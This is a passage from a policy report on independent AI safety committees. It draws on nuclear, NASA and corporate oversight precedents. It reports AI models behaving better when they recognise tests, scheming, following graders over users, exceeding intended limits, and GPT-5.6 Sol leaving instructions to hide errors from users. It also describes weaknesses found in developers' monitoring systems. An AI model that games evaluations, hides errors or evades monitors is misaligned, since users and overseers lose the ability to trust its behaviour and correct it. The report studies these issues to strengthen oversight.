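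The lack of a record is only weak evidence that the committee played no part in stopping GPT-6.1 Astra, as a rough calculation with invented percentages shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the committee helped, and a 20% chance that OpenAI would say so if it had. OpenAI's silence then lowers the probability that the committee helped to about 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9). If the law required developers to publish every intervention, and they did so 95% of the time, silence would lower it to about 5% (0.025 ÷ 0.525). A duty to publish would make it much easier to judge whether a committee was working.

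OpenAI's first annual report on its mission would be an obvious place to start disclosing when the committee has halted or delayed a model, as Not For Private Gain has asked. The memorandum requires the report but doesn't specifically require that disclosure.

### Members and their ties

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback while working at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. He was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, but warned that these were subjective estimates. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

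Few companies would appoint a director who says this in public, and Christiano has the technical knowledge to challenge the company's evidence. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and by that standard his appointment proves little until the committee does something outsiders can check.

Christiano's arrival also helped OpenAI meet a deadline. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, not serve on the company's board. California's version refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Even so, *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano meets the requirement, but calls it the bare minimum.

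Kolter and Christiano are the only members of the foundation's 11-person board who do not also sit on the company's board. D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, served on the committee in 2024 and still sat on both boards in September 2026. If all three remain on the committee, Kolter and Christiano are a minority of its known members. The memorandum bars only the chair from the company's board, and it does not stop the foundation's directors from replacing committee members they find difficult.

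D'Angelo also runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Not For Private Gain counts five other foundation directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Altman has invested in some of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data centre fund.
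- David Vélez and Robin Vince run Nubank and BNY, which are both customers.

These five help choose the committee's voting members, though they may not vote on it themselves. Taylor testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to dismiss the committee, but it was an odd description of a foundation with the power to stop the company's releases.

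Even a committee member with no personal stake in OpenAI serves a foundation whose wealth is mostly OpenAI stock. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation held about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The mission-only rule requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions, but the foundation's charitable spending depends on its OpenAI shares. A statute could reduce the conflict by barring committee members from the company's board and giving an outside body the power to appoint and remove them.

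## Information, technical staff and budgets

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but only if its members find out that something is wrong. Management runs the tests, keeps the incident logs and writes the summary that members read before they decide, so a committee with a veto can still depend on management for all its information.

A summary can mislead committee members even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of passing a safety test on any one attempt. If the developer runs the test five times, the model has an 83% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.7⁵), and management can then truthfully report that it passed. The members would need all five results to see that the model usually fails. It is also hard to settle later who knew what. For example, people still dispute what Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors in 2023.

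### Rights to information

A safety committee law should give members the following rights and let them share these rights with their staff and evaluators.

| Right | What it should cover | What management could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test results | Every run, including failed and abandoned ones, and the version of the model used | Report only the best run |
| Incident logs | Every serious alert and how staff responded, even if they dismissed it | Describe a break-in as a minor fault |
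| Access to models | The version due for release, earlier versions from training, and a version without safeguards | Demonstrate a safer version |
| Access to staff | Interviews with any employee, without a manager in the room | Choose the witnesses |
| Notice | Warning of each decision the committee controls, before management announces a date | Ask for approval the night before a launch |
| Private meetings | Regular meetings with the heads of safety and security | Have an executive listen in |
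| Employee reports | A confidential channel and a ban on retaliation | Punish whoever spoke up |

Members should also be able to order new tests, because existing documents are unlikely to reveal a problem that nobody at the company looked for.

Interviews and internal documents can add a lot to a published report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's staff and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. A safety committee should have at least as much access as an outside reviewer.

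Employees will use a confidential channel only if they trust it. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones.

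Whoever is right, an employee who reads about the case might reasonably decide to keep quiet. The law should therefore protect anything an employee tells the committee, its staff or its evaluators, even if the company's confidentiality rules forbid it. If the company fires someone within a year of such a report, it should have to prove that it had another reason.

### NASA after Columbia

These rights would produce far more material than five part-time directors could read, so the committee needs technical staff. After the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme they had to check. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that the investigators found a "broken safety culture" in which cost and schedule took priority over safety.

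The board recommended an independent technical authority. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board. According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could grant waivers, which let a shuttle fly without meeting every standard. It would also run the hazard reporting system, decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs.

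The board also wanted a separate safety organisation with "line authority over all levels of safety oversight", according to Spaceflight Now. Safety staff would then report to that organisation instead of to the managers whose work they checked.

A frontier developer could use much of this list. Its technical authority would decide whether a model could go ahead without meeting a requirement in the company's safety framework. The authority, rather than the on-call staff, would also decide what counts as an anomaly.

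The funding rule is just as important, because safety staff who are paid from a programme's budget can lose their jobs whenever the programme has to save money. Warwick reports that NASA's shuttle budget and workforce shrank by 40% in the 1990s, though that figure covers the whole programme, not just safety.

NASA's changes included a new Engineering and Safety Center. NASA wrote in its March 2004 plan that the centre was already providing "independent testing, analysis, and review" across the agency. This gave NASA a useful second opinion on technical problems, but that is different from the power to refuse a waiver. The board had also asked for annual reports to Congress on its longer-term reforms, because it did not trust the agency to stay vigilant for more than a few years after the accident.

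The shuttle flew 22 more times without another fatal accident before it retired in 2011. This is only weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 shuttle flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 68% chance of completing 22 flights safely without reforms.

### Who does the technical work

A safety committee could hire its own staff, take charge of the developer's safety unit or pay external evaluators.

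Staff employed by the committee itself would have the clearest loyalties, because the committee would control their pay and promotions. They could follow a model from early training to release and tell members which questions to ask. But they would know the developer's systems less well than the engineers who built them, and people with the right skills could earn more working for the developer.

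A company's safety unit already knows the systems and hears about problems early. If it reported to the committee, it would resemble NASA's technical authority. The committee would need to control the unit's budget, pay and promotions, or the unit's staff would still have to please management. Controlling pay would be difficult because employees of AI developers often own shares in the company. The unit also should not judge safeguards it designed.

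External evaluators bring their own methods and can compare several developers, but their independence depends on the contract. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that firms with other significant business with a developer should not do this work.

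Evaluators who refuse developers' money have to find donors. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, but smaller groups may struggle to do the same. If the committee paid evaluators from a budget it controlled, the money would still come from the developer, but management could not threaten to withhold it.

A committee would probably work best if its own staff planned each review and checked the evidence, the company's safety unit reported incidents, and external evaluators ran the tests that need specialist skills.

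### What happened to the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Both companies then negotiated the terms themselves, so the results show what access outsiders get when no law requires it.

Anthropic gave METR this access in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic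 grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

This is a generous arrangement for an outsider. But in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend much of their time keeping up with internal documents. Other evaluators get less, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

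OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors on 16 November. Apollo has a team of six for four months. The team can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

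In his blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that OpenAI had not kept its pledge. A safety committee would first want to know whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, but he pointed out that none of the four assessors will check this.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is the most useful to OpenAI's safety committee. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study, starting in December, of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment for the study. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to redact other non-public information. The committee will still receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to it.

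OpenAI still approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. A law should give both decisions to the committee, which could then send evaluators wherever it had doubts.

Time can also limit an investigation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

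### When a model recognises a test

Even complete test results can mislead a committee, because a model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes several studies Apollo carried out with OpenAI. One, from 2025, stress-tested OpenAI's training designed to stop models from scheming, or secretly working against their developers. Another showed that models' awareness of tests and oversight affects their behaviour. In a third, as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly followed what a grader seemed to reward rather than users' instructions.

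Jackson reports that Robert Kirk, who leads the UK AI Security Institute's alignment red team, found GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulations concerning even if the model suspected it was being tested. He was concerned because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it had stated that some of the targets were real.

Testers look for this awareness in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This works only if the model writes down what is influencing it. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor if it states its intention to cheat. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

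The monitoring systems also have weaknesses. METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had found others at Anthropic in March. A model's written reasoning can still expose misbehaviour, but finding none is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

The following example uses invented numbers. A model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but it recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 1% of tests:

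observed rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised) = 5% × 0.2 = 1%

The testers could try to correct for this by discarding every test in which the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested. But if the model mentions only half of its suspicions, they would discard 40% of the tests and calculate a misbehaviour rate of about 1.7% (1% ÷ 0.6). If the developer's limit were 2%, the model would pass even though its actual rate is more than twice that limit.

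The committee should therefore ask how often the model mentioned being tested, and compare its test results with logs of how it behaved when employees used it for real work. The committee should also have evidence from earlier versions of the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

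### A budget for one review

Suppose a committee has four weeks to review a new model. In the first week, its staff read the developer's evidence, interview employees and choose which tests to repeat. The staff and a team of external evaluators spend the next two weeks testing the model and checking incident logs. In the last week, they report to the members, who meet the head of safety privately before voting. The day rates and computing costs below are assumptions.

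| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review leader and three engineers | 80 days at $2,500 | $200,000 |
| Two analysts for the incident logs | 20 days at $2,500 | $50,000 |
| Lawyer | 5 days at $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Four external evaluators | 80 days at $3,500 | $280,000 |
| Five committee members | 15 days at $5,000 | $75,000 |
| Computing | 10,000 test runs at $50 | $500,000 |
| Reserve for follow-up tests | 20% of the items above | $225,000 |
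| Total | | $1,350,000 |

This is about 0.3% of the $500 million that the developer in the earlier illustration gained by releasing a model two months early. The review could also be worth its cost to the public. In the earlier veto example, where a model had a 2% chance of a $10 billion flaw, catching one more of every hundred flawed models was worth about $2 million per review. The review would therefore pay for itself if it raised the share of flawed models caught by 0.7 percentage points, or by about seven points if only one model in 500 had a serious flaw.

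OpenAI would have an estimated 17 reviews a year, at a total cost of about $23 million. Because four-week reviews would often overlap, the committee would need two teams, or 12 technical staff. Paying them all year would bring the total to roughly $25 million.

A large developer can afford such a committee but may struggle to find the people. Six committees would need 72 technical staff, besides the external evaluators. Developers with fewer releases could manage with one team. A new law could also phase in the reviews, starting with the most capable models.

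The committee should set its own budget, as an audit committee does under Rule 10A-3, and the developer could publish the total each year to discourage waste.

### Secrets, clearances and duplicated work

Every extra person with access to a model's weights or security plans is another possible source of a leak. Evaluators also have security problems. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. The same month, OpenAI (2026) reported that during tests at two outside partners, its models had gone beyond the intended limits.

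Committee staff and evaluators should examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and equipment. This would make theft harder, but it could also let management watch what they read and guess what worried them. The law should bar executives from looking at records of what staff and evaluators read unless the committee agrees or there is a suspected security breach. Evaluators should give the committee their full findings and remove secrets only from the public version, as Transluce plans to do.

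Some evidence about weapons or cyberattacks may be classified, so officials could show it only to people with a security clearance. If the developer's executives had clearance and the committee did not, its members would have to rely on management's account. At least two voting members and two of their staff should have clearance. But the government decides who gets clearance and could refuse a critic, so clearance should not be a condition of joining the committee.

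Developers have a legitimate interest in vetting the people who enter their offices. OpenAI, for example, can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But a company could also use these grounds to keep out a persistent investigator, so it should have to give written reasons for each objection and let the committee decide.

A large staff could repeat the developer's work, which would waste money and could make the developer's own engineers less careful. The committee's staff could instead check a random sample of the developer's reported results. If 5% of the results were wrong, checking 60 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 1% were wrong, the chance would fall to about 45%. A sample would almost certainly miss a single serious incident among thousands of test runs, so the committee would still need employees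 who are willing to report one.

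## Safety review committees at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants in the United States and Britain have had safety committees for decades. These committees only advise, and the power to stop a reactor stays with the operator and the regulator, so they are not a precedent for a veto over AI releases. But legislators could borrow many of their rules on membership, minutes and how to handle rejected advice. Legislators could also learn from a near-disaster in Ohio in 2002, which several layers of internal review failed to prevent.

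### Two boards at one American plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants. Each licence includes technical specifications that the operator must follow. The specifications for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio required one review board at the plant and another at company level, according to the NRC's *Amendment to Facility Operating License* (1980).

| | Station Review Board | Company Nuclear Review Board |
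|---|---|---|
| Members | Technically qualified plant staff | Holders of ten company posts, plus qualified people added by the chairman |
| Minimum meetings | Monthly (by 1988) | Every six months, after a busier first year |
| Work | Reviewed changes to equipment and operating rules, violations and possible hazards | Reviewed major changes, violations, unexpected defects and the station board's minutes, and oversaw audits |
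| Advised | The plant superintendent | The company's president |

The superintendent did not have to follow the station board's advice. If they disagreed, the board had to notify a vice president and the company board in writing within 24 hours, but the superintendent still decided the matter. He also sat on the company board, so he could help review his own decision.

People responsible for running the plant could make up only a minority of the company board's quorum. But no member had to come from outside the company, and one ran the company's fossil fuel plants. The board was therefore independent of the plant's daily operations but not of the company's interests.

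The station board also decided whether a proposed change raised an "unreviewed safety question", which broadly meant that it could make an accident more likely or more serious than the plant's approved safety analysis assumed. The operator needed the NRC's permission for any such change. Under the Davis-Besse rules, the people who made this judgement worked for the superintendent. A frontier developer would have to make a similar judgement about whether a change to a model was material.

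Part-time committee members cannot examine every small change an AI developer makes, so having two boards could still be useful. A staff group could screen all changes, while the independent committee read the group's minutes and reviewed the most important changes. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already does work similar to the station board's. A law could require developers to tell the independent committee within 24 hours whenever management rejected the staff group's advice. This would cost almost nothing, and the committee would learn of disagreements in time to act on them.

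### How the rules moved out of the licence

Many plants had similar boards, based on the industry standard ANSI N18.7. When a plant's technical specifications contained the details of its board, an operator that reorganised its staff often had to ask the NRC to amend its licence.

In December 1995, the NRC's *Relocation of Technical Specification Administrative Controls Related to Quality Assurance* said that operators could move these requirements into their quality assurance plans. They could either copy the old rules or describe their review bodies and refer to the standard. After that, an operator needed the NRC's approval only for changes that reduced the commitments in its plan. It could also extend the time between some audits to as much as two years in areas where the plant had performed well.

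This saved the NRC and the operators a lot of paperwork, and the committees remained compulsory. But it also gave companies more discretion to decide that a change to a committee was too minor to need approval. Less frequent audits are also risky, since a plant may seem to be performing well only because earlier audits missed something.

A safety committee law could divide its rules in a similar way. The statute should set the members' independence, their right to information and their power over releases. The developer could keep details such as meeting dates and report formats in a document it can change after notifying the regulator.

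### Licence Condition 13

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates British nuclear sites and attaches a standard set of conditions to their licences. Licence Condition 13 requires the operator to have a nuclear safety committee and ask for its advice on matters affecting safety. The condition's full text is in an inspection guide that ONR updated in March 2026.

The operator must appoint at least seven members, including at least one who is independent. Five members must attend each meeting, and one of them must be independent, so four employees and one outsider can hold a valid meeting. An employee who cannot attend may send a deputy, but the deputy does not count towards the five.

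ONR does not treat members as independent if they benefit from the operator beyond their committee fees. This excludes employees, directors, contractors and consultants. A retired employee may count as independent, but not as the only independent member. Someone whose employer works for the operator may also count if effective internal barriers separate that person from the work.

The exclusion of directors matters for AI because the White House Accord calls for independent committees made up of directors, none of whom would count as independent under the British rule. However, the British rule requires only one outsider, and an AI law that adopted ONR's definition should require a majority of outsiders.

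The operator chooses the members but must send ONR their names, qualifications, current jobs and relevant experience. A member cannot stay on the committee if ONR objects. This is simpler than having an outside body choose everyone, and it would suit a regulator with few staff. But the condition has no rule on removal, so it does not stop the operator from removing a member who asks difficult questions.

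ONR must also approve the committee's terms of reference, and the operator cannot change them without ONR's agreement. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated nuclear sites before ONR, explained that an operator who departed from approved arrangements would commit an offence. OpenAI, by contrast, only has to give California's attorney general advance notice of a material change to its committee's authority.

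### When the operator rejects advice

Within 14 days of each committee meeting, the operator must send ONR a full and accurate record of the discussion and any advice. If it intends to reject any of the advice, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and explain why. ONR also expects the operator to record its reasons in the minutes of the meeting where it rejected the advice and share them with the committee's chair.

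ONR counts a committee's comment as advice only if ignoring it could significantly affect nuclear safety or lead to a breach of the licence conditions. Other comments go into the minutes, and the operator can reject them without notifying ONR. This prevents many trivial notices, but it also gives managers a reason to argue that an awkward warning was only a comment. Under an AI law, the committee should decide which of its statements count as advice.

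The condition sets no waiting period between notifying ONR and going ahead. This may matter little for a reactor modification that takes months, but a developer can release a model in minutes. If a committee advised that a model's monitoring needed repair, the developer could notify the regulator that it rejects the advice and release the model an hour later. An AI version should therefore bar the release for at least five working days after the regulator receives the notice.

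Urgent proposals can bypass the normal meeting, but only under arrangements that the committee has considered and ONR has approved in advance. As many members as practicable must give their views, and a full meeting must consider the proposal as soon as possible afterwards. ONR does not allow operators to use this procedure for commercial convenience.

### Why British committees only advise

ONR does not want an operator to require its committee's approval for anything, because this could undermine the committee's advisory role. Executives make the decisions, and the operator remains responsible for safety. The committee can still conclude that a safety submission is inadequate and recommend rejecting it.

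There is a reasonable argument for making AI safety committees purely advisory too. Members who have approved a model may be reluctant to admit later that it was dangerous, and executives could use the committee's approval to avoid blame. An advisory committee would have less reason to defend past releases when it investigated incidents.

Britain's nuclear regulator provides a further safeguard beyond the committee. According to the Health and Safety Executive, an operator needs the regulator's consent for certain actions and must show that they are safe. If a committee's advice worries the Office for Nuclear Regulation, it can use its own powers. An AI law that copied the committee without giving a regulator similar powers would leave management free to reject the committee's advice and release the model.

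The company behind Sizewell C, a plant planned for eastern England, set up a "shadow" safety committee in 2019, almost five years before the company's licence came into force in May 2024. Inspectors watched part of a meeting, interviewed members and read the minutes. ONR's *Approval of Nuclear Safety Committee Terms of Reference* (2025) records that the committee had ten members, five of them independent, and that several also served on the committee for Hinkley Point C, a similar plant. These members could bring lessons from one project to the other.

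Before an AI law takes effect, shadow committees could review real releases without any power to stop them, and the regulator could check whether they asked useful questions. Legislators might then give the power to delay or veto releases only to committees that had done this work well.

Directors appointed by shareholders can receive the Sizewell C committee's papers and attend its meetings as observers. ONR did not think this would affect the committee's work, and it was satisfied that shareholders would not decide nuclear safety matters. The arrangement would be harder to justify at an AI developer, because members debating whether to delay a model's release might speak less freely in front of an investor's representative.

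### The Diablo Canyon committee

In California, public officials choose the members of a safety committee for Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant run by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). Under section 712.1 of the state's Public Utilities Code, the committee has three experts. The governor, the attorney general and the chair of the state's Energy Commission each appoint one from candidates nominated by the president of the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

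The members serve staggered three-year terms, according to CPUC. So no single official can appoint a majority, although one person controls the list of candidates. The company chooses none of the members, so the committee is much more independent than the Davis-Besse boards or a British nuclear safety committee.

The committee is also hard to abolish, because the statute requires it to continue until the plant has stopped operating and all its spent fuel is in dry storage. Its charter also goes through the state regulator. PG&E submitted the current version in *Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee Third Restatement Charter and Compensation Letter* (2023) to comply with a decision by the regulator, which accepted it a month later.

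The committee can examine the plant every year and make additional visits. It meets in public and makes recommendations, but it cannot order PG&E to shut the plant. Federal law leaves nuclear safety regulation to the NRC, so California could more easily give the committee access to the plant and a public forum than control over the reactor.

States could face a similar limit on AI if Congress overrides their laws on how companies build models. They might still be able to have a committee that inspects developers and publishes recommendations, but not one that can veto releases. The committee would need to inspect more than once a year, because a company may release several models in that time. It would also have to keep some findings private, since publicizing a model's weaknesses could help attackers.

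### The hole at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole in the steel lid of its reactor vessel. The hole covered 20 to 30 square inches and went through all 6.63 inches of the structural steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold pressure, was holding back the pressurised water inside. If the lining had failed, the reactor would have begun losing the water that cooled its fuel.

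Davis-Besse's cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water had leaked through a crack in one of the nozzles that pass through the reactor's lid, and the acid had dissolved the steel around the nozzle. The industry had known about such leaks for years, and the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the event was preventable.

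The plant had its own warning in 1998, when acid corroded three nuts on a valve. One lost 30% of its metal, another 93%, and the third dissolved completely. In May 2001 an engineer from the plant told an industry workshop that staff had failed to recognise red or brown deposits as a sign of serious corrosion. The presentation ended with the words "May your boric acid always be white!" At the time, the plant's lid was still covered in deposits that staff had not fully removed.

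Workers had tried to clean the reactor lid during a refuelling shutdown in April 2000, but they took the cleaning equipment away after one day without consulting the engineer in charge. Some managers knew that deposits remained. One manager told investigators that the schedule had influenced the decision to stop.

Tests reviewed by the task force suggested that boric acid could corrode steel at about four inches a year. At that rate, it would take about 20 months to eat through 6.63 inches, slightly less than the time between the April 2000 cleaning and the plant's shutdown in February 2002. Nobody measured the corrosion as it happened, so the hole may have grown more slowly over a longer period. But a board that met every six months might have had only three meetings in which to notice such a problem.

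### What the reviewers missed

The company's Nuclear Review Board did notice in 2001 that an active leak from the reactor's cooling system was fouling equipment that cooled the air around the reactor. The task force pointed out that the plant's staff already knew this. The board's observation did not lead anyone to find the source of the leak before the acid had eaten through the lid.

The quality assurance department did worse. In its audit of the April 2000 shutdown, it praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the lid and the engineers' "noteworthy persistence". The auditors later told the task force that they had relied on a written report and had not looked at the lid, watched the cleaning or seen the videotapes of it. A former senior manager had watched a tape showing the lid before the cleaning, so the evidence was easy to obtain.

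Davis-Besse also had an Independent Safety Engineering Group, created after an equipment failure in 1985. It reviewed the search for leaks in 1999 and found several weaknesses, but nothing seemed to improve. The company disbanded the group in 2000 and gave its work to the quality assurance department. The NRC's 1995 letter had also let operators move requirements for such groups out of their technical specifications, though it is not clear that this affected Davis-Besse.

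An internal complaint might have made up for these failures. The task force learned that someone had complained about how thoroughly workers cleaned the lid, but the company's ombudsman apparently never processed the complaint under the employee concerns programme. A confidential reporting channel helps only if someone outside management checks how reports are handled.

The plant's engineers were also overworked. Between 1991 and 2001, the engineering budget fell by almost 60% after inflation and the engineering staff shrank from 218 to 123. Some employees did not report problems because managers often assigned the extra work to whoever had found them. ONR expects British committees to review changes in workforce size, outsourcing and safety culture as well as individual safety documents. An AI committee should do the same, since a developer could keep its testing policy unchanged while cutting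 the staff who carry it out.

The NRC made mistakes too. It knew about symptoms of the leak but did not connect them. In 2001 it asked operators of plants at high risk of nozzle cracks to inspect the nozzles by the end of December. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until spring, so the NRC began preparing an order to shut the plant. It then accepted the operator's arguments for running the plant until 16 February.

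### Would a different committee have helped?

The British duty to report rejected advice might not have prevented the corrosion. It would have applied only if the company's board had recommended a specific action, such as keeping the reactor shut until engineers found the leak, and management had refused; merely noting the leak would not have been enough. Sending the board's minutes to the NRC might also have added little, because the NRC already knew about some of the symptoms.

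Outside members might have been more willing to ask for the videotape, and managers would have found it harder to dismiss their concerns as another department's complaint. But the members would still have needed to know the tape existed. Members chosen by state officials could also have accepted the audit's description of a clean lid.

A better remedy would be to make the committee track each serious problem until someone resolves it. For every repeated warning, the developer would name a person responsible for fixing the problem, set a deadline and show the committee evidence that the problem was gone. If the deadline passed without that evidence, the committee would have to decide whether work could continue. This rule would have forced someone at Davis-Besse to choose openly between searching for the leak and restarting the plant.

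The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* reports that the task force made 51 recommendations and that the agency's senior managers endorsed all but two. The recommendations included guidance on assessing old, unresolved problems and on how schedules affect work during shutdowns. Both would be useful subjects for an AI committee, especially when a launch date is close.

Before the plant could restart, the operator also commissioned an independent study of its safety culture, described in Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003). The NRC allowed the plant to restart in March 2004 and issued an order to the operator at the same time. In April 2005 it proposed civil penalties of about $5.45 million.

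### The industry's own inspector

American utilities also inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO sends experienced nuclear staff to evaluate plants and reports its findings privately to the companies. It sets its own standards and can compare plants across the industry, but it cannot revoke a licence.

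INPO's influence became clear at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had already criticised the plant's management but had not got the changes it wanted. In early 1988 it told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its recovery plans did not deal with failures among senior managers. The company's chief executive and president soon left, and the NRC allowed the plant to restart the following year.

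A private inspector can tell a board of directors that its executives are the problem, which a safety committee working for those executives may be afraid to do. But INPO's criticism had much more force once the NRC had closed the plant, because Philadelphia Electric could not sell the plant's electricity until it convinced the NRC that management had changed.

AI developers could create a similar body, perhaps through the meetings on safety standards they agreed to hold under the White House Accord. It could give a safety committee an outside view of whether its company's practices were worse than its rivals'. However, most American utilities in the 1980s served separate areas and had little reason to hide good safety practices from each other, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and may not want a rival's engineers looking at their models. The inspectors would therefore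 need to work for the body full time, and its rules would have to stop companies from using it to agree on release dates.

### What AI developers lack

Nuclear committees work alongside a regulator that can revoke a company's licence or order a reactor to shut down. American AI developers generally do not need a licence to release a model, so if a regulator received notice that a company had rejected its committee's advice, it might have no quick way to respond. The law could let the regulator temporarily block a release after such a notice. Without this power, the notice would mainly be a record for investigators to use after something had gone wrong.

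The NRC also stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They can watch work, talk to staff and notice problems that never reach a committee. METR's six employees at Anthropic have some of the same advantages, but they are there with Anthropic's permission and lack a regulator's powers. Resident inspectors are not enough on their own, since Davis-Besse had them. An AI regulator would also need people who could combine what inspectors saw with incident reports, complaints and the committee's minutes.

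Nuclear reviewers can also rely on engineering standards developed over decades. They can measure how much steel is missing from a reactor lid and compare it with the thickness the design requires. AI developers have no comparable way to measure how well a model's safeguards still work after users have spent months looking for ways around them. The nuclear industry also has written standards for running the review process, including the American Nuclear Society's *Managerial, Administrative, and Quality Assurance Controls for the Operational Phase* (2012), which the society reaffirmed in 2017.

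Reviewers can be misled by even a well-established limit. Davis-Besse's technical specifications limited how much cooling water could leak, but the task force found that rapid corrosion could occur at leak rates far below the usual limit. The plant's leak detectors could not directly measure such small leaks. A model could likewise score below a developer's danger threshold and still cause serious harm in a way the test was not designed to find. Committee members should ask what a test could have missed, even when the model passes comfortably.

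## Safety governance imposed on Boeing and Pacific Gas and Electric

Boeing and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) each set up or rebuilt a board safety committee in 2019, after disasters that killed hundreds of people. Both companies then had further serious failures. Courts, prosecutors and regulators made other changes at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the committees helped. California also passed a law that year rewarding power companies for having such a committee, and the law's wording is a closer precedent for AI than either company's record.

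### What directors must monitor

Delaware requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor risk, and two rulings applied this duty of oversight to physical safety.

The first, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, a listeria outbreak in 2015 killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and that managers had kept bad test results from the directors.

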